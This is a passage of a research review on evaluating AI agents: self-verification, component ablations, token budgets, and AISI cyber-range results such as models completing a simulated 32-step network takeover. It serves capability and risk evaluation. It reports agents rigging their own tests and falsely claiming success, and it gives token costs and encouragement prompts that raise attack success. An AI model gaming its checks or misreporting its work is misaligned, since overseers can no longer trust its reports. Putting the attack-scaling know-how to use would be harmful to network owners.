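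Wang and colleagues call this "self-validation drift". Their prompt may have encouraged it by asking the agent to run "a simple test" before finishing. Even so, an agent that understood the purpose of the work would have tried the paper's main program.

Some errors are also inherently hard to see. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the most common error was the agent failing to make a required change. Checking each proposed action is a poor way to catch this, because the agent never proposes the missing action.

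Writing more tests does not necessarily help an agent solve more problems. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair faults in real software. Of 500 problems, GPT-5.2 solved 72% and wrote new test files for only 2%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63% and wrote them for 98%. When prompted to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, so its total stayed at 359. When prompted not to write tests, Kimi read half as much text and solved 13 fewer problems, a difference that was not statistically significant.

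Those agents could still run a project's existing tests or try a quick command, so the experiment measures the value of writing new test files, not of checking in general. Test quality also matters. *REAgent* (2026) reports that only 13% of the tests models wrote without special guidance were correct, meaning they exposed the original fault and passed once it was fixed. It also reports that even imperfect tests can help.

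### When the evidence is out of sight

Agents notice failures much more often when there is an explicit signal, such as an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. Even the 59% overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 27% of trials without any fault. Prompting the agents to check after every tool call did not close the gap.

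*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested whether a better judge could make up for missing evidence. In their July study, an agent edited a website to attract more sign-ups, and a hidden simulator calculated how many each version would get. The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but 56% did not increase sign-ups.

In one setup, a stronger model decided whether to keep each change. It saw the complete files, the edits and its own earlier decisions, but not the simulator's figures. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. Its reasons sounded sensible. For example, it approved a neatly designed banner that made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23.

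Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task whose requirements it could check by reading the files, such as the presence of an email field and the length of the text, and its false approvals fell to zero. This supports their view that the judge lacked evidence rather than intelligence, but the second task was also a simple checklist, so the tasks differed in more than what the judge could see. The study is very small, with three runs of six changes for each arrangement, and the judge accepted only about nine changes on the sign-up task. The researchers also invented the simulator's preferences, so even an expert in web design might have guessed them wrongly.

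When only changes that raised sign-ups went through, the agent did nearly as well with a plain yes or no from the simulator as with the full figures. The site ended with an average of 110 sign-ups when the agent saw only the yes or no, and 113 when it saw the figures.

### Checks that did more harm than good

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) reports both the checks that helped and those that did not. In the system it describes, a language model reads an agent's failed runs, proposes changes to the scaffold and keeps those that pass a trial. In several settings, the system tried adding a final auditor to re-examine finished work.

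On AMA-Bench, which asks questions about records of other agents' work, one auditor compared every answer with the raw files. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting 5 and making 9 wrong. On LoCoMo, which asks about long conversations, another auditor changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that nobody could be sure.

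Add-ons for programming tasks failed in other ways:

- Agents that graded their own checks sometimes copied the program's formula into the expected answer, so the check could not fail.
- A separate reviewer found real bugs, but fixing them did not turn any of the hidden tests from fail to pass.
- A component that attacked the finished code improved two tasks, at 18 to 43 times the usual number of tokens.

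In UltraHorizon, where agents must discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment, a check that demanded sufficient evidence delayed the answer in every trial run and lowered the score by 10 points. With an early version of another check, the agent submitted an answer in only 2 of 6 runs. When the agent also had tables of past observations, it submitted in 5 of 6. The developers wrote in their log that "verification rejects, it cannot identify". An agent that learns its answer is wrong still needs a way to find a better one.

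The checks that Vestrum kept run earlier, with access to the relevant evidence. On AMA-Bench, the scaffold compares each note with its source when the agent writes it, and in development this repaired 17 of the 18 notes examined. Parashar and colleagues later switched off such checks in two finished systems and changed nothing else. The score fell from 70.8 to 64.1 on part of UltraHorizon and from 75.1% to 73.2% on LoCoMo. Each drop was about half of Vestrum's gain.

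The evidence against final auditors is weaker than the evidence for early checks. Together, the two auditors repaired seven answers and broke fifteen, a difference that could still be chance, and both worked with small models. One LoCoMo variant with extra auditors scored slightly higher overall than the version Vestrum kept, though it differed in other ways. Luo and colleagues found that their trained agents turned a correct solution into a wrong one in under 2% of runs. Those agents could run their work and see the result, whereas the question-answering auditors mostly had to reread the material and form a second opinion.

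### One skill or several?

If self-verification were a single transferable skill, an agent that learned it on one kind of task should do better on others. Duan and colleagues looked for this transfer within individual runs. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. What the agent learned from the first recovery seems to have helped mainly with errors of the same type, but the gap could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix than others.

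The training experiment by Luo and colleagues gives modest support for transfer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs not used in training, the two larger students improved by 2 and 4 points and the smallest lost 2. Copies of the students trained on the teacher's whole runs lost between 6 and 26 points, so learning to check at least did not make the students narrower. But terminal tasks and software repairs both let an agent run its work and read the errors, so it is still unclear whether the skill would carry over to work without that feedback.

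The habit of checking work seems to be general, and recent agents largely have it. Detecting errors depends heavily on whether the task supplies a usable signal, and fixing them depends on knowing the subject well enough to find a better answer. Self-verification is therefore a plausible keystone skill for long tasks with frequent, accurate feedback. If an agent can't see whether it has succeeded until late in the task, or at all, more checks may achieve nothing.

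Dangerous capability tests should give the agent the same feedback it would have in the threat model. A test that reveals failed checks to the agent may overstate its ability, and one that hides them may understate it. Reporting error detection and repair separately also helps, because an attacker can compensate for weaknesses in each in different ways. A person with no expertise can often tell an agent that its program still doesn't work, as can an outside grader that accepts repeated submissions, but fixing the program takes a person or model that understands it.

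## Agents with several components removed in turn

The experiments on memory and on self-verification used different agents, tasks and scores, so it is hard to tell which skill matters more. Removing several components in turn from the same agent gives a better basis for ranking them. Four studies published between December 2025 and October 2026 did this, all on harmless tasks, and their rankings have little in common.

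### The four agents

*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads a machine-learning paper and writes the program for the paper's experiments, one file at a time. After each file, the agent saves a short summary of what the file does and how other files can use it, so it does not have to keep all the code in its context. It can also look up example code from related projects, and at the end it tests and corrects the program. The full agent scored 73.5% on the 20 papers of PaperBench Code-Dev, but each ablation covered only three or five papers.

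Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AEL*, had an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 manage a portfolio of ten shares. They tested it on the last 28 of 208 trading periods. The agent remembers past trades and learns which way of searching that memory works best. It also reflects from time to time, writing an explanation of recent successes and failures for its next prompts. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the variability of returns, scaled to a year.

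In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present T2A, a method for improving scaffolds. They ablated a scaffold that T2A had built for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments. The scaffold has "skill cards" (written facts and procedures added to the prompt when they apply), a check that blocks certain mistaken actions, and a memory of what the agent has seen during the current task.

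In *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that carries out ablations. It takes the published code of a model that predicts how cells respond to genetic changes, gets it running, and removes parts of the model to find out which ones matter. They tested the agent on three such models, then ran an ablation on the agent itself by removing parts of it.

| Agent | Component removed or replaced | Score with it | Score without it |
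|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 papers | Retrieval of example code | Up to 70% higher | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| DeepCode, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5 papers | File summaries | 0.70 to 0.92 on three papers, 0.72 and 0.76 on the others | 0.33 to 0.43 on three papers, 0.62 and 0.66 on the others |
| DeepCode, 3 papers | Final verification | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| AEL, 28 test periods, 5 runs | Warm-up | 2.13 | 1.25 |
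| AEL, 28 test periods, 5 runs | Reflection | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| T2A, 241 tasks | Any one of cards, check and memory | 85.2 | 65.0 to 70.9 |
| AblateCell, 3 models | Split between planner and executor | 88.9% | 65.4% |
| AblateCell, 3 models | Library of domain knowledge | 88.9% | 70.2% |
| AblateCell, 3 models | Learned choice of what to ablate next | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| AblateCell, 3 models | Separate working copy for each ablation | 88.9% | 88.9% |

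DeepCode's final verification raised scores by 3.7% to 6.5%, or only 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. The file summaries added at least 27 points on three papers and 10 on each of the other two.

Removing the warm-up hurt AEL's performance most. The warm-up is 15 periods in which the agent makes predictions before it starts to learn, so it is a rule about when learning begins and hardly a skill. Everything Xu and colleagues added to the agent lowered its score, which fell to 0.41 when the agent also learned which planner to use, to 0.43 when it learned which individual tools to use, and to 1.02 when it extracted reusable skills from its experience. They attribute this to the short record, since 208 periods are too few to learn which of six planners works best. The test is also noisy. A simple rule that favours rising shares, with no language model, scored 1.44.

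### From failed runs to a revised scaffold

An ablation shows that a component matters to a finished agent, but not which component an unfinished one needs. T2A tries to find this out from records of failed runs. A second agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, does the diagnosis and the revision:

1. The task agent works through a set of training tasks while the scaffold records what the model saw, what it replied, which action the scaffold carried out and what happened.
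2. Scripts pick out every run that lost points and group the runs by visible features, such as ending on the same kind of action.
3. The development agent reads examples from each group and proposes a cause, along with the conditions under which it applies. It looks for counterexamples among related successes and failures, and leaves a case unresolved if the records do not settle it.
4. It changes the part of the scaffold where the work broke down. If the model lacked a fact, it rewrites a card. If the right card existed but never reached the prompt, it changes the rule for retrieving cards. If the model had the card and did not follow it, it may add a check that blocks the wrong action.
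5. Before testing the change, it writes down which tasks should improve, which successful tasks must stay successful, and what would prove that the new code had run.
6. It keeps the change only if all these conditions hold, and the next round of runs shows which problem to work on next.

In one case from ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the agent had to fetch a mug but took a cup, although the card with the right rule was in its prompt. In 9 of 13 failed runs, the agent had not followed guidance it had received, so the development agent turned the rule into a check that blocked objects of the wrong type. The first version also stopped the agent from picking up a lamp it needed as a tool. The corrected version raised completed tasks from 85 to 98 out of 120, but 17 tasks that the original scaffold had completed now failed. In 16 of them, the agent's first mistake was trying something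 that was not yet possible or no longer needed, such as picking up a second object while still holding the first. With checks for these mistakes, the agent completed 118 of the 120 tasks.

The method seems useful beyond the particular scaffolds it produced. Wang and colleagues gave the method's instructions to another automatic system for improving scaffolds, without changing that system's test procedure. The system's scaffolds then scored 21.6 points higher on ScienceWorld, averaged over three attempts. One weakness is that the development agent writes its own conditions for success and judges whether it has met them, with no human review.

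Wang and colleagues also used the ScienceWorld ablations to test the diagnoses, by counting how often each removal brought back the error that the component was meant to prevent. Without memory, the number of tasks in which the agent kept repeating observations whose results it already knew rose from 14 to 48. Without the cards, the number of tasks with a wrong fact or answer rose from 4 to 28. Without the check, the number of tasks in which the agent committed to a forbidden answer rose from 0 to 30, and 16 more tasks ended in outright failure, 12 of them at the forbidden action.

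These counts show that each component worked as intended, but we can't use them to rank the components by importance. Removing memory caused the largest increase, but a repeated observation may only waste a step, while a wrong commitment can end the task.

T2A's records also support the moving-bottleneck hypothesis. On AppWorld, where agents write Python to operate everyday applications, the small model Qwen3.5-9B at first failed 384 tasks because it could not make valid calls to the applications. With the final scaffold, it completed 216 of these, failed 150 for other reasons, such as changing the wrong items, and failed only 18 for the original reason. Making valid calls would therefore have ranked as the main bottleneck before the revisions but near the bottom afterwards.

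Fixing one weakness can even lower the score. On ScienceWorld, the ReAct loop reduced the share of Qwen3.5-9B's runs with badly formatted replies from 13% to 3%, but outright failures rose from 29% to 62%. In most of the additional failures, the agent made progress sooner than before but later made a fatal mistake.

### Why the rankings disagree

The results disagree partly because the papers use the same names for different components. "Memory" means summaries of files in DeepCode, observations from the current task in T2A, and lessons from earlier trading periods in AEL. "Verification" in DeepCode is a final pass over a finished program, while T2A's check runs before the agent takes a step it may not be able to undo. T2A's check has the larger effect, which is consistent with what Parashar and colleagues found when they compared early checks with final auditors.

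A component's effect depends on the task. Xu and colleagues also tested AEL on routing customer support tickets, where reflection raised accuracy from 71% to 84%. In a simplified version of the method that sorted newsgroup posts, reflection made no difference (25.3% with it, 25.4% without). The best strategy for searching past examples stayed the same throughout the newsgroup test, so the agent had nothing to discover through reflection. In the ticket test, the late tickets required a search strategy that the agent did not have at the start.

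A component that ranks first with one base model can rank last with another. Retrieving example code added up to about 25 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues think the stronger model already knew the usual ways of writing such programs. They tested the file summaries only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results cannot be combined into one ranking for either model. The choice of model also mattered more than some of the components. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.29 on three papers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.72 and 0.82.

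The effect of removing a component also depends on what the agent does in its place. When Li and colleagues removed DeepCode's summaries, the agent instead dropped its oldest messages as the context filled up. It lost the definitions of basic parts of the program before it had written the code that used them. The experiment therefore compares organised notes with deleting the oldest messages, and a better fallback might have narrowed the gap. In AblateCell, a single agent did the work of both planner and executor, and random choice replaced the learned choice of ablations. In T2A, the measured loss from removing memory may be too small, because Wang and colleagues hid the memory from the model but let the check keep using it.

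Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's reflection with one from a different part of the same run, similar in length and style but about other events. The agent scored 1.54, slightly below the 1.68 it scored with no reflection. The benefit of reflection therefore seems to come from its content, not from the extra text in the prompt.

Finally, the components' order of importance depends on the measure. Removing the split between planner and executor reduced AblateCell's task success the most. Xia and colleagues also measured how accurately the agent identified the five most important parts of each biological model. Accuracy fell from 93.3% for the full agent to 89.7% without the split, 70.0% without the domain knowledge and 53.3% without the learned choice of ablations, which had made almost no difference to task success. Removing the separate working copies affected neither measure but increased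 the time taken from 45 minutes to 78.

Grading rules have a similar effect in the other studies. PaperBench Code-Dev grades programs without running them, while DeepCode's verification mostly fixes faults that stop a program from running: misspelled variable names, missing software libraries and wrong command-line arguments. A grader that ran the code would probably have given verification more credit.

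ScienceWorld's scoring magnifies the loss from removing T2A's check. It gives −100 for a fatal mistake, so a task that goes from full marks to failure loses 200 points. If all 16 newly failed tasks would otherwise have earned full marks, they would lower the average by 16 × 200 ÷ 241, or 13.3 points, which is most of the loss from removing the check. If failure scored zero, the same tasks would lower the average by 6.6 points.

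### Combinations

Only Wang and colleagues tested every combination of the components they ablated. They ablated three, which gave eight combinations. The score was 85.2 with all three components, between 65.0 and 70.9 with two, between 46.5 and 57.4 with one, and 37.7 with none. On average, the first component added 14.4 points, the second 16.7 and the third 16.4. The losses from removing each component alone add up to 49.3 points, close to the 47.5 lost when all three were removed.

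The components therefore contributed almost independently on average, unlike the parts of the Minecraft memory system. This may be because each T2A component was designed to address a different error. In such an agent, removing one component at a time gives a fairly accurate estimate of what each contributes, but only testing the combinations could show this. The result comes from one run of each version of one agent, and Wang and colleagues left out the changes they could not switch off separately.

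Separate experiments on AEL covered the four combinations of memory and reflection. The agent scored about 1.3 with neither, 1.41 with reflection alone, 1.68 with memory alone and 2.13 with both. The interaction effect is about a third of a point, which would mean that reflection helps mainly by improving the use of memory. But scores varied so much between runs that chance could easily explain this effect. Even the difference between memory alone and both together was not statistically significant.

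Two versions of AEL show how much a component's value can depend on the rest of the agent. In the earlier version, removing the learned choice of individual tools cut the score from 1.51 to 0.26, so the component looked essential. Xu and colleagues then fixed faults in the code that assigned credit for good results and simplified the agent. Adding the same component to the new version cut the score from 2.13 to 0.43.

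### What a sound ranking would require

To rank the components soundly, a study would have to test all of them on the same tasks with the same model, then repeat the test with weaker and stronger models. It would also have to tune every version equally, run each one several times, specify what replaces each missing component, and report more than one measure. None of the four studies does all of this. T2A comes closest on combinations and number of tasks, and AEL comes closest on repeated runs.

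Some components are also hard to remove cleanly. About half of the failures in AblateCell's own experiments on the biological models occurred because the agent could not match a component named in the paper to a piece of code. About a fifth were crashes in the altered program, for example because another part still expected data from the missing one. Removing a component from an agent can cause the same kind of crash, which would look like proof that the component was vital.

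The main obstacle to testing every combination of components is the number of runs. T2A's eight versions took 1,928 task runs. Testing them with three models and three repetitions would take 17,352, and doing the same for five components instead of three would take about 69,000. A smaller design adds each component to the bare agent and removes each from the full one, which for five components needs 12 versions instead of 32. If adding a component and removing it give sharply different estimates of its effect, as in the invented example of code execution and memory, the evaluator can then test the pairs likely to explain the difference. This design can still miss a component that matters only in a partly equipped agent, so evaluators should also test any partial combination that is likely under their threat model.

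## Token budgets, context compaction and repeated attempts

Most ablations, like most capability tests, use a single token budget. An agent that fails may lack a skill, or it may have run out of tokens before it could use it. The difference matters for safety because an attacker can supply more tokens just by paying for a longer run, which is easier than supplying a missing skill.

### Six models with more room to work

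*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores change with the token budget. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It covers three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all run with one simple ReAct scaffold.

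The five benchmarks were FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), Humanity's Last Exam without its multiple-choice questions, and the hard part of HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria for grading answers in medical conversations. The agents had a shell and Python for the first three and no tools for the other two.

Three changes gave the agents more room than usual:

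- Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, replacing earlier steps with a summary that the model had written.
- The agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, a prompt invited it to refine the answer or try something quite different. A separate model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

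Each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs, the only feedback was an acknowledgement of each submission. In the other five, the model was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the agent later replaced it. The success rates for runs without feedback therefore still apply only if somebody can pick out the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often found a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

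### What the extra tokens bought

The table shows average gains in percentage points. The first column of gains compares the largest budget that published tests typically use with the one in this study. The last column compares one long run with ten short runs that share the same total budget.

| | Budget increase (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from ten short runs |
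|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

The gains can't be added together because they overlap. Agents spend some of their extra tokens on new submissions. The FrontierMath figures are also rough. The study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so an 11.7-point gain is between one and two problems.

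The software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large, so McFadyen and colleagues started measuring after most of the benefit had come. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, starts from a lower budget and finds that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%.

Feedback on correctness made a statistically significant difference to eventual success on only two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, it nearly tripled the gain from resubmitting, and agents kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions, most of which were short new attempts at an answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, agents got 90% of the gain within three or four submissions.

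HealthBench is unusual in that a larger token budget didn't help, with all six models levelling off within 16,000 tokens, yet resubmitting and parallel runs both seem to have helped a lot. Part of the explanation is that the benefit of resubmitting came within the first three submissions, which use few tokens. The measures also differ, because McFadyen and colleagues converted HealthBench's continuous score to a pass or fail for resubmissions and parallel runs, with the pass mark at the median of 0.38.

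The grader may explain some of the rest. It was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger models by 0.2 or more, about equally often in each direction. An agent with ten attempts needs only one pass, so an error in its favour can count as a success, while an error against it often makes no difference. The 28-point gain is therefore probably too high, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, as they would in an average.

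### Cyber tasks and The Last Ones

McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from two AISI cyber evaluations, in which agents had feedback and compaction too. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text, and allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models tested on these tasks were still improving at the limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the score by roughly the same number of points. Older models levelled off early, so testing them with a small budget had been reasonable.

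Larger budgets also lengthen the estimated time horizon. In its July follow-up, AISI estimates that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar result from Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

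The 14-hour figure is shaky. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the suite in May took experts 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens, so these tasks cannot measure how much a larger budget would help that model. The evidence that larger budgets help is much stronger than the evidence for how much they help.

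The other evaluation, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solutions, in 3 of 10 runs with a budget of 100 million tokens. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

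By July, no model that AISI tested had completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped the test at 10 million would have reported that no model could carry out the attack, and they might have looked for a missing cyber skill.

A tight token budget lowers scores on long tasks first. On AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, though with wide variation. Measured time horizons and estimates of their growth therefore depend partly on the token budget. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

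But models can stall even with a large token budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of cyber skill or an inability to plan over a long run.

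Attacking harder networks takes even more tokens. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected simulated network that both models solved in every completed run. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. With a limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of its successful runs would have failed. Few serious attackers would find $168 an obstacle, so a risk assessment should assume they can buy this many tokens.

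### Why checking matters

AISI observes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If each attempt is right 20% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer 89% of the time. But an agent that cannot tell which answers are right has to pick one at random, so it still succeeds only 20% of the time.

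Now suppose the agent checks each attempt and keeps trying until one passes. With the average pass rates from Luo and colleagues' Terminal-Bench study, 90% for right solutions and 39% for wrong ones, its final answer is right 37% of the time. It stops after about two attempts on average, so a budget for a hundred would not help. If only 5% of wrong answers passed, its final answer would be right 82% of the time, and it would need between four and five attempts on average. Better checking therefore makes the final answer more likely to be right and lets the agent use more tokens productively.

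The results with and without feedback support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, the larger budget added 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it. On FrontierMath, where agents could test ideas in Python, it added 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it. Feedback seems to have mattered most where it gave agents a check they could not make themselves.

The agents behind the 8.3 points had neither tools nor feedback, but they didn't have to identify their right answers, because the scoring rule gave them credit if any submission was right. Even an agent that is poor at judging its own work can benefit from a large budget when there is a reliable outside check.

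HealthBench also fits AISI's observation, but it is weaker evidence. McFadyen and colleagues note that the curve could also be flat because the questions depend on knowledge the model either has or lacks, because the grader could not recognise better answers, or because the scaffold suited the benchmark badly. A direct test would remove an agent's ability to check its work while keeping the task the same, but none of these studies included one.

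On this evidence, reliable checking is a better candidate for a keystone than a large token budget. An agent that can reliably check its work can use tokens to persist, recover from mistakes and solve problems that it gets right only occasionally, all of which look like separate skills.

### Budgets that agents leave unused

A larger token budget cannot help an agent that stops before reaching the limit. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, agents that failed despite feedback had usually begun to repeat themselves. On four of the five benchmarks, between 86% and nearly all of the failed runs ended this way. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a large share of the failed runs, 39%, used the whole budget. So the immediate problem in most failed runs was a lack of new ideas. The rule that ended runs for repetition may have stopped some agents just before they changed course, but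 it applied only after several equivalent answers.

A June 2026 experiment suggests that agents often do less than they could. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would like. The researchers limited how many scores the agent could request from the judge. As they raised the limit, the agents requested more scores in total but used a smaller share of the limit.

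The researchers then tried several ways of getting better results:

- They told the agent that the task could be learned and that near-perfect scores were possible. This improved its results without making it request more scores. With GPT-5.5 in place of Opus 4.6, that message alone raised the result from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalised scale.
- They answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually declared that it had nothing left to try. On average it left more than half of its allowance unused.
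- They refused to accept a final answer until the agent had spent 95% of its allowance. The agent used up the scores by retesting old prompts in large batches.
- They replaced the agent after each submission with a fresh copy, which received a summary and all the earlier files. Alternatively, they compacted the context every 40,000 tokens. These two methods worked best with a large allowance.

Together, the encouraging prompt and the fresh copies roughly doubled performance at every token budget. Forcing an agent to use more tokens helped much less than giving it a reason to think the task was possible and a shorter record to work from.

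McFadyen and colleagues used compaction to keep runs going after the context would have filled up. In this experiment it helped long before that point, apparently because agents with a shorter context explored more. The experiment covers one kind of task, with five hidden judges, so the effect may be larger or smaller on other tasks. The encouragement was also true, but an evaluator often does not know whether a dangerous task is possible for the model. An attacker could tell the agent that it is anyway.

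Removing one limit can expose another. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gave an agent a longer history of its previous steps. Fewer runs got stuck until they hit the step limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly claiming success because it still could not tell whether it had finished, and performance stopped improving.

### How the budget can reverse an ablation

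An ablation can give opposite results at different token budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but this took 5 to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below those totals, each short run ended before the agent could make meaningful progress. An evaluator comparing the two designs on SWE-Bench Pro would therefore prefer the long run at 10 million tokens and the short runs at 30 million.

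The preferred design also depends on the model. Newer models generally gained less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the full budget.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) followed four commercial coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 problems where better solutions earn higher scores. They compared each agent with the simplest alternative, restarting many times and keeping the best result. If ten independent attempts compete with one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the ten win with odds of 10 to 1. Those odds equal a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so restarting gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

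Several agents improved faster than this at first because they could build on their earlier work. After the first few compactions they lost this advantage, and eventually they improved more slowly. The summaries may have lost useful information. Liu and colleagues also suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then has trouble switching. On a puzzle about packing shapes, one session did best when the total budget was small. At 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one by 264 points (equivalent to winning about 82% of the time) and beat ten by 355 points.

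A scaffold's advantage can fade in the same way. On the same puzzle, a method that evolves a population of programs led an ordinary coding agent by more than 300 points near 100,000 tokens, but the ordinary agent had caught up after about a million. An ablation would therefore make the evolutionary search look like a keystone at the lower budget and nearly useless at the higher one.

Agents can also work in teams, as an alternative to one long run or many separate ones. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten teams of ten agents beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks.

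Compaction is an example of a component that can matter a great deal at one token budget and not at all at another. The budget counts all the text an agent reads at every step, including text it has read before. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the agent's record, the context reaches 130,000 tokens at step 65, when the agent has used about 4.3 million tokens in total. With a budget of 2.5 million, the scaffold would never compact anything, so removing compaction would change nothing. With 30 million, an agent without compaction would run out of context long before it ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues left compaction on in every run, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

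An evaluator should therefore repeat an ablation at two or more budgets, including one large enough for the complete agent's score to have levelled off. If that is too expensive, the cost per success can help choose a budget. This measure, which AISI takes from the security company Irregular, divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that almost no attempts succeed, falls as more attempts finish, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. At the lowest point, an attacker pays the least per success on average, but some tasks can be solved only with a larger budget, and an attacker who needs just one success may be willing to pay for it.

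## Cyberattacks and the hardest steps in the attack chain

A simulated network such as The Last Ones tests a whole attack at once, so a failed run alone does not show which skill was missing. Security specialists divide attacks into stages. In March 2025, Google DeepMind used this division to look for the stages that require the most resources from attackers and to test whether AI could reduce those requirements.

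### The attack chain

The most common version of the attack chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software or a convincing message (weaponization) and gets it to the target (delivery). A flaw in the target's software or a person's mistake then lets the attacker in (exploitation). The attacker sets up lasting access (installation), opens a channel for controlling the compromised machine (command and control) and finally steals, encrypts or destroys something (actions on objectives).

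Real attacks are less orderly. An attacker who has reached one machine often has to study and exploit the next, and one who already has a stolen password can skip several stages. The model is still useful to defenders, because blocking any stage that the attacker cannot avoid stops the attack.

### From 12,000 attempts to 50 tests

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make expensive stages cheap. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which has kept such attacks out of most people's reach. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation. They assemble a "basket" of typical attacks and assess how AI changes the cost of each stage.

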